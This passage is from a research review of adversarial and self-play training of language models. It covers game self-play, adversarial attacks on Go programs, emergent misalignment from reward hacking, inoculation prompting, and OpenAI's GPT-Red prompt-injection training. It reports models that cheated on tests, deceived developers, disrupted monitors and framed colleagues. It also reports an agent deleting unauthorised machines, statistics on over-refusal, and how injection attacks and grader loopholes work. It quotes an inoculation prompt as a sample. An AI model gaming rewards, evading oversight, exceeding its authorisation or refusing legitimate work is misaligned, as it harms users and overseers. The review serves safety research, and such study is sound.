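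Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model, reasoning scores rose at first, then levelled off below those from self-play. The learner's win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret as the learner exploiting a static opponent. But the win rate could equally have risen because the learner was getting better at the games, so the early plateau in reasoning scores is better evidence for their view.

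Self-play can also impair a model. The player who moves first usually has an advantage, so the researchers compared each result with the average for that player's role. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

Later work questions how reliably game skill transfers. Feng, Yin and colleagues argue in *STRATAGEM* (2026) that a reward for winning strengthens both general methods, such as working through every case, and tricks that apply only to one game. When they ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's score on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, fell from 50% to 45%. SPIRAL had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% for the same model and test. The set has only 40 problems, so the five-point drop amounts to two problems, but the gap of more than 16 points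 between the two results after training is harder to attribute to the test's small size.

Their remedy changes how much the model learns from each game:

```
learning signal  =  φ · (result − expected result)  +  0.2 · ψ
```

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the model's reasoning was, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning developed over the game. A win by a trick that applies only to that game therefore counts for little. The new method reached 60% on AMC-23 and beat the SPIRAL run on eight of nine tests. But GPT-4 assigned both φ and ψ, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's judgement of good reasoning rather than from the games.

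*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 26 new games. Smaller models first learned to imitate a larger model that played these games against itself, then trained by playing against themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. Across four models, self-play added only 0.3 to 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came from copying the larger model's reasoning.

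Ordinary reasoning problems are sometimes a better source of that reasoning than games. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8% when trained on the larger model's solutions to ordinary problems instead of its games. Mistral-Nemo's average rose from 43.1% to 53.7% with the ordinary problems, but only to 47.9% with the new games, and it was 42.7% with SPIRAL's three games.

### A convention that works only with a copy

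An earlier experiment found little benefit from strict competition. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 negotiate with a copy of itself over books, hats and balls. Each player valued the items differently. After talking, both privately wrote down what they would take, and the deal counted only if the two lists added up to the whole collection. A player's reward was

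own points + λ · (other player's points)

The players cooperate when λ = 1, each is scored only on its own points when λ = 0, and one player's gain is the other's loss when λ = −1. After every 500 games, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average scores.

After several rounds, the model's average score with human partners rose from 4.6 to 11.6 when λ was 1, and from 0.8 to 4.9 when λ was 0. Under strict competition, it reached more deals with its copy but did no better against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests with people it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games. The model had learned to write down what the *other* player should receive instead of its own share. Its copy made the same swap, so their lists matched each other but not those of other players. This resembles a distorted prior, since the model applied an expectation that was correct in training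 to partners who did not share it.

These results don't directly contradict SPIRAL, which tested mathematics rather than negotiation with people. The training also differed. Liao and colleagues also kept deals that scored zero, because few strictly competitive games ended with a positive score, and this rewarded agreement however the players reached it. In tic-tac-toe, the rules determine what each move means, so two copies of a model can't benefit from sharing a misunderstanding.

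Even the successful versions mostly learned to complete the game. With λ = 0, the share of the model's games against a copy of itself that ended in a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores were almost unrelated to the amount of training.

### Go programs and new attackers

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described attackers that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though amateurs could defeat the attackers. Go should still be a favourable case for adversarial training. Programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, the game has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attack.

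KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the known attack to the program's training. The new versions defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained others that beat them. One won 91% of games against the version from December 2023, using a different strategy. Another won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when the program used 65,536 search steps for each move. (The researchers consider 64 steps enough for superhuman play.)

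They then tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved program. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the next attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program, won 59% of games at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536.

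The training did offer some protection against unfamiliar attackers. A separate attacker, which had never played against the earlier versions, won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, the organisation behind the study, slightly overstates the result when it concludes that robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

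Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, with differences that barely matter to a human player. The program had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general pattern, which amateurs pick up easily. It also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version that had not trained on attacks when both used the same amount of search. Adversarial training therefore gave the program a narrow skill and somewhat impaired its general play, although Go doesn't force a trade-off between resisting attacks and playing well.

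Changing the network design did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because an opponent with the same flaws as the learner will rarely expose them. These results date from 2024, and newer programs may be harder to beat.

### What separates broad gains from narrow ones

The evidence is strongest for varying the opponents. In GAMESMITH, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average reasoning score from 59.1% to 63.5%, with the number of recorded games held constant. With all 29 families, adding more recorded games beyond about 1,000 made almost no difference. These figures come from the imitation stage, but they match the finding from jailbreak training that variety matters more than quantity.

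An opponent that adapts can supply some of this variety. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. In the Go experiment, however, nine rounds of training produced mostly versions of one attack. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many the program could train against.

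Training must also require the learner to do the work that the skill involves. Li and colleagues trained some models on the larger model's moves with the reasoning removed. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score fell from 45.5% to 28.8%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 53.5% to 13.3%. A model trained this way can learn which moves to make but stop working them out.

For safety training, the equivalent danger is a reward that the model can earn by refusing. PAIRED's adversary earns nothing from impossible mazes, and Self-RedTeam's defender loses points for refusing harmless requests. The evidence that such rewards prevent over-refusal is indirect, because it comes mainly from comparing methods that also differ in other ways. The evidence from Go suggests that these rewards are not enough to make a defence general, since a Go program can't win by refusing to play and its resistance to attack still turned out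 to be narrow. Rewards for completing the task probably help preserve a model's existing abilities, while the range of opponents has more influence on which new attacks it can resist.

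## Training environments that reward cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding model could make its program exit before any test can fail. The training described so far was meant to produce good behaviour, though it sometimes had side effects. A training environment that allows reward hacking rewards bad behaviour instead. The model might learn to cheat only on that kind of task, or its behaviour might get worse in general.

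Several experiments have found the second result, which researchers call emergent misalignment. How far the misconduct spreads varies a lot between models and depends on how the training prompts present the cheating. None of these experiments trained models to resist attacks, but they show how a training environment can change a model's defaults, as jailbreak training does when it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

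### From one bad habit to general misconduct

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised extremists in conversations unrelated to code. The original study also included a control in which the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misconduct in the original tests, so exposure to insecure code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggested that, unlike code supplied on request, code that secretly endangers the user can't be explained without assuming bad intentions.

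In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. They told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on artificial documents that described them. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and on unrelated tests it also deceived its developers, cooperated with people who wanted to misuse it, and tried to undermine research on AI safety.

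Ordinary safety training was only partly effective. Dubiński and colleagues report that training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which presents the cheating as acceptable during training. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

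### Two replications

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or environments, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat anyway under most settings.

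The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. In the four most misaligned of these runs, the misconduct rate averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across the tests. Most of it came from two tests, one about disrupting a monitoring system and the other about framing a colleague for wrongdoing. When two of the models learned about the cheats from documents instead of from prompts, the average rose as high as 12.8%, and one model framed the colleague in 65% of trials. But that model's comparison version, trained with the loopholes closed, had also drifted towards misconduct. The largest model's misconduct rose little in the runs with prompts and fell in a set-up that combined prompts and documents.

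These models may be less prone to the effect. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned one of them on the original insecure code, misconduct rose by only about 4 points. They had also replaced the automated judges with a stricter one because the old ones had counted gibberish and confusion as misconduct, so their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result from a simpler environment. They gave 103 coding problems to Llama-3.3-70B, with a prompt that described two ways to cheat. The problems' tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail them. Misconduct on unrelated evaluations rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

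The two replications also got different results for inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny found that it kept misconduct close to the level seen in models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and the highest rates of misconduct on their two main tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. However, they tried it on only one small model, with a setting that they later suspected had limited misconduct, so there may have been little for the prompts to prevent.

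### Inoculation prompting

The method is easiest to follow in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a developer has a set of coding answers, some of which cheat. The developer adds an instruction to each request that asks for the cheating, trains the model on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) did this with answers that just returned the value needed to pass the one visible test. One instruction asked for code that would pass that test but give wrong results for anything else.

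Even when every training answer was an example of cheating, the model trained with this kind of instruction wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four instructions, it did better than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned from the answers to follow requests and write valid code, but not to cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

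The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. Fine-tuning lowers

loss = −log P(next token | request and instruction)

and the push on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 − P. If a model would almost never cheat unasked, P might be 1%, and the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises P to 90%, the push falls to 0.10. (These probabilities are only illustrative.) The model already produces the behaviour under the instruction, so training has less reason to change how it behaves in general.

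Some evidence supports this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, the instructions worked even though the starting model didn't follow any of them, so the explanation is incomplete.

A separate study, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on emergent misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misconduct caused by three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. The last dataset contains nothing harmful, but training on it without the prompt still produced some misconduct. In all three cases, the inoculated model kept the narrow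 behaviour it was trained on, such as writing insecure code, even when tested without the prompt.

Whether a bad training environment spoils a model's general conduct depends partly on the context in which the model cheats. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated and ordinary models had the same coding problems and the same ways to cheat, and the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end. The inoculated models had also read that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and their misconduct spread much less.

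It is less certain that inoculation prompting works by giving permission. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes the assistant as worse than the training data suggest, but doesn't permit anything. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, one member of the project says they first expected the method to work by keeping the model obedient, since a model that cheats on request is following instructions. They now think it works by making the model behave worse than the data, so that training does not strengthen its tendency to act like a cheat. Either account could explain the results. Permission should be enough if the first is right, but the second calls for a prompt that brings out at least as much bad behaviour as the data contain.

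### Doubts about the method

Part of the protection may come from changing the prompt, regardless of what the new prompt says. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to show the new behaviour only after that sentence. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about a planet or a description of a perfume designer. One irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misconduct in the insecure-code experiment. The benefit of a working inoculation prompt disappeared when they replaced it with many rewordings, so that no fixed sentence marked the training examples.

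Their models were fairly weak, and each result came from a single run. Other experiments suggest that the content of the prompt matters too. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention flawed code, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation lowered misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that such prompts beat placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing. It should have vanished if the models had only learned to misbehave after a certain sentence.

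The explanation based on surprise can also be tested without a prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, first trained a small set of added weights to produce only the bad behaviour. They kept these weights attached and frozen while training a second set on data containing both good and bad behaviour, then discarded the first set. The deployed model showed less of the bad behaviour, as predicted. The method also worked where prompts fail, for instance when a safety-trained model refuses to produce hate speech on request. However, the version that suppressed bad behaviour most strongly also retained less of the good behaviour, and results varied too much across nine tests to show how much the method improves on prompts.

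Inoculation prompting also has practical limits. The developer has to know what the bad behaviour is to ask for it. Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed prompts specific to the cheat. Small changes in wording can also matter. On a mathematics task where the model had learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Removing the bad behaviour may not be enough either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely went on to correct the user's mistake on a similar mathematics task.

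### Misconduct that depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it. The remedies were mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable. The researchers asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code.

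| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

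The last row qualifies the result of the original control experiment. The legitimate request had not fully prevented the misconduct in GPT-4.1, but the misconduct appeared only when questions resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o trained on the same data showed almost none (0.3%), so this effect also varies between models.

Training on harmless chats after the bad data left very little misconduct, even when the cue was present, but mixing the chats into the bad data left a great deal. When insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the cue, nearly as often as when it made up 90%.

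Inoculation prompts can later trigger the behavior they were meant to suppress. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data in which a small share of the answers matched Hitler's biography, always in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in that format. Most models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so at most 1% of the time when tested without it. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100%, and it was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

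Anthropic's set-up may be less exposed to this problem because the model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues approximated the first condition by having GPT-4.1 give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuning it on those answers. With the prompt present, it gave misaligned answers to the general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on another model's answers without reasoning, and 3.1% when the answers came with their reasoning. The researchers think the reasoning acts as a further inoculation because it often explains that the user wants a wrong answer. They did not test full reinforcement learning.

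In these cases, the model misbehaves only in contexts that resemble its training, but it does so in many ways that its training didn't include. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the data is unlikely to test for the cue that triggers the misbehavior. Adversarial training is not a dependable fix, since Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that it can hide a fault deliberately trained into a model instead of removing it.

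### Text about cheating

A model can also learn about cheating without being rewarded for it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of artificial documents, one describing a Claude that often cheats and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of cheating. Training a small Claude model on the first set raised its cheating rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 2.9%.

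Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests, but some weaker ones remained. The documents could also have a delayed effect. In another experiment, models first went through training that left them reasoning very little about how to maximise reward. The researchers then put them in an environment that encouraged cheating, and the models that had read about a cheating Claude began to reason about reward much more than the others.

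Jose and Stastny tested whether documents that call cheating acceptable could inoculate a model against misconduct after it learns to cheat. They first trained the model on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. Its answers then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat, mainly on the test about disrupting a monitoring system, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded that test.

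They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct. Documents written to create a new link worked as intended. After reading that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The experiment used one model and one environment, and different documents might do better. Still, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted what it would learn from cheating, which complicates the idea that a model's inferences about its environment determine the outcome.

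### Harmful text in pretraining

Some exposure to bad material can make later correction easier. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several corrections, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxic language as it writes, and preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies.

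The table shows the toxicity of the models' writing on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by their loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 2.60 | 49.50 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.12 / 2.62 | 29.07 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 2.68 | 37.62 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 / 2.71 | 27.45 / 2.73 |
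| Weak steering | 36.30 / 2.63 | 16.25 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.88 | 2.63 / 3.23 |

Training on toxic text made every corrected model less toxic, although it made the uncorrected model more toxic. Weak steering is the most useful comparison because it cut toxicity to less than half the clean model's level with almost the same loss. Strong steering reduced toxicity the most, but it impaired ordinary language much more. Steered models became more toxic again when more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

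Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is the direction, of length 1, that represents a concept. If toxicity overlaps heavily with another concept, steering away from toxicity disturbs the other concept too. In a tiny artificial network, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, they checked only how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations. With 25% toxic text, accuracy was about one percentage point higher on average, though more parts of the network became very good at it.

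This result comes from one small model, and offensive language is a much simpler fault than cheating. The toxic text alone also did not protect the model from attack, as optimised jailbreaks succeeded on 82% of 200 harmful prompts with it and 80% without it. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% with the toxic text and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

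## Observations of deployed models

Developers report that their newest models resist far more prompt injections than earlier ones. They publish much less about how training against these attacks affected the models' general ability and their responses to harmless requests. They also usually compare a model with its predecessor, which differs in many ways besides its exposure to attacks during training. Observations of deployed models can therefore show that a model has a skill or a fault, but rarely what caused it.

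### Ordinary tasks turned into attacks

The largest documented case is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues report that training it took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. They built most of its training environments from ordinary tasks, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code, so that the defending models faced attacks during normal work.

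In each round, a defender model starts a task, and the training system interrupts it when it reads outside material, such as a web page or a file. An attacker model receives a goal and may change only a designated part of that material. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward. The defender then continues the task with the altered material. It earns a reward if it ignores the planted instructions and finishes the original task. Both models learn from the result.

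With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness.

The best evidence that this kind of training causes robustness comes from a smaller experiment, in which copies of a small GPT-5 model trained against different attackers. The copy that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, ahead of copies that faced fixed attackers. The experiment measured only resistance to attack, so it doesn't show how the training affected the model's other abilities.

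OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 apparently did not take part in the self-play. It learned from a very strong attacker, but probably not from one that was still being trained against it.

Google has also worked on defending its Gemini models against prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues group Google's 2025 study with earlier methods, in which the attackers either had no special training or had trained on narrow goals in a few environments.

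### Resistance to injected instructions

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks held out of its training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the set. The sets contain attacks that had already succeeded against other models, so these figures probably understate how well it resists typical attacks.

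In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in scenarios from a public competition that it had not been trained on. Under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, since it had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition except one, which the researchers attributed to a grading error.

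Neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker that adapts to it. Competitors wrote their attacks for earlier models. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. The Go program KataGo also rarely lost to attackers it had trained against, but often lost to the next attacker.

On one hard class of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. OpenAI had discovered this class with an early version of GPT-Red, and the test attacks came from a model trained to specialise in it, so the gain is on attacks like those in training. The difference also reflects everything else OpenAI changed over the several versions between the two models.

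Scores for the versions in between show how hard it is to tell what caused an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of known injections that each model resisted. Connectors link a model to services such as email and calendars. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Terra and Luna are cheaper.

| Model | Injections in connectors | Stronger injections in search results and function calls |
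|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Most of the gain on connectors came with GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues say in their paper that GPT-5.2 was the first production model they trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, but in their announcement they say it was GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, most of the gain came before this training began.

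Even a low success rate can leave an agent exposed to a persistent attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August update. GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own message, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material the model reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. At 3.77%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 18 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others, but the average rate per attempt still understates the risk from repeated attacks.

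Sol did slightly worse than the two cheaper models. A weaker agent may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, which would lower the attacker's success rate even if the agent had no skill at resisting. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because Luna did worst on the search and function-call test.

Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve in the same way. OpenAI found that Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors against jailbreaks spread over several messages. This fits the training, since GPT-Red had practised much less on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns. With GPT-5.6's filters in place, the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests without modification. The testers often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to block those they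 reported, but the testers expect to find more. GPT-5.6's skill at resisting injections therefore seems fairly specialised.

### Refusals and general ability

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge whether training against GPT-Red's attacks impaired its models. In their paper, Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among their measurements, but they report no results for it or for general ability in the main text or the appendix. In the announcement, they state that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected" and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but they give no numbers for either claim.

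The many ability scores in the system card don't suggest a broad decline. On a test of clinical tasks, Sol scored 60.5, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. On a test of predicting how viral proteins behave, the two models were level. Sol was slightly worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a difference OpenAI thinks may be noise, and at avoiding overwriting a user's files (0.83, down from 0.88). But even where scores rose, GPT-5.6 might have scored higher still if it had been trained without GPT-Red's attacks. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the attacks and one without. The copies could be small, so the experiment need not be expensive.

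OpenAI does publish refusal figures for biology. The table shows the share of severely harmful requests that each model handled safely and the share of harmless requests that it did not refuse. The last two columns give the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from these shares, counting every safe reply to a harmful request as a refusal. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

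| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% | 2.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% | 2.28 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% | 3.11 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% | 3.87 | 0.35 |

GPT-5.4 refused more readily than GPT-5.2 but was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Later models were much better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1% of harmless requests, though it handled slightly fewer harmful ones safely than GPT-5.5.

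Nearly all the scores for harmless requests are consistent with a set of 92 prompts. If the set was that size, Sol refused only one, so its exact d′ means little. But the drop in wrongly refused requests, from 30% in GPT-5.4 to 1% in Sol, is far too large to be chance. OpenAI had added training examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, where earlier models were weak. This training was for biology and included work against jailbreaks, so the rise in over-refusal at GPT-5.4 and the later fall are little evidence about GPT-Red. The fall does suggest that a developer can reduce over-refusal without giving up much safety by training on both sides of the boundary.

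Other models from 2026 show no single pattern. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on subjects covered by its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A higher threshold for refusing could produce both results. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused more cybersecurity requests than Sonnet 4.6, both harmless and harmful. It also resisted injections better, according to Anthropic, though there is no evidence that one change caused the other. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results can't be compared directly because each uses its own prompts and graders.

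Users' complaints about refusals are a poor guide to the effects of adversarial training, because filters can change faster than models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. These blocks come from classifiers separate from the model. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its cybersecurity safeguards, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Because they also interrupt harmless work, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

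### Misplaced suspicion

An agent with a distorted prior might ignore a legitimate instruction because it looks like an injection. Agents often read material containing instructions they should follow, such as a note in a software project explaining how to run the tests. In GPT-Red's environments, however, the planted instructions are hostile and the defender can usually finish its task without them. Rewarding the defender for finishing the task therefore gives only partial protection, because a defender that ignored every instruction in outside material would still earn full reward on many of these tasks. GPT-5.6 also trained on ordinary tasks, which may have corrected the habit. A published rate of wrongly ignored instructions would show whether it did.

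Faulty grading could teach the same habit. In some of GPT-Red's environments, the defender must obey a developer's rule while the attacker writes the user's message. Attackers learned to win by exploiting ambiguities in the rule. For example, one rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. A defender trained on enough such cases could learn to resist ordinary requests. Attacks of this kind also make up one of the tests on which GPT-5.6 improved, so part of its higher score could come from resisting ordinary requests more often, which can't be checked without the over-refusal results.

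A model might also treat ordinary use as a test. OpenAI looks for this by having another model search the chain of thought for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge the answer. A model that wrongly believes it is in a toy environment may be careless with real files, and one that behaves well only because it suspects a test may not behave well when it doesn't suspect one.

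In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol showed somewhat more metagaming, or suspicion that it was being tested, than GPT-5.5, especially on impossible coding tasks. The suspicion was correct, since these were tests. To approximate ordinary use, OpenAI takes past conversations and has the new model write the last reply. Metagaming was extremely rare in these replies. It also stayed rare throughout training in tests of whether the model follows the developer's instructions over conflicting ones, which are the tests most like GPT-Red's direct attacks. This is fairly good evidence against a general habit of suspecting tests, although the monitor can detect only suspicion that the model writes down.

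The most serious misbehaviour that OpenAI observed in GPT-5.6 Sol was going beyond what users intended. As a coding agent inside the company, it did this more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It tended to treat actions as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden them. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause. A model can apparently be very suspicious of instructions in a web page and still be too confident about what its user wants, so adversarial training on one source of instructions need not make it cautious in general.

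### Models' accounts of their own training

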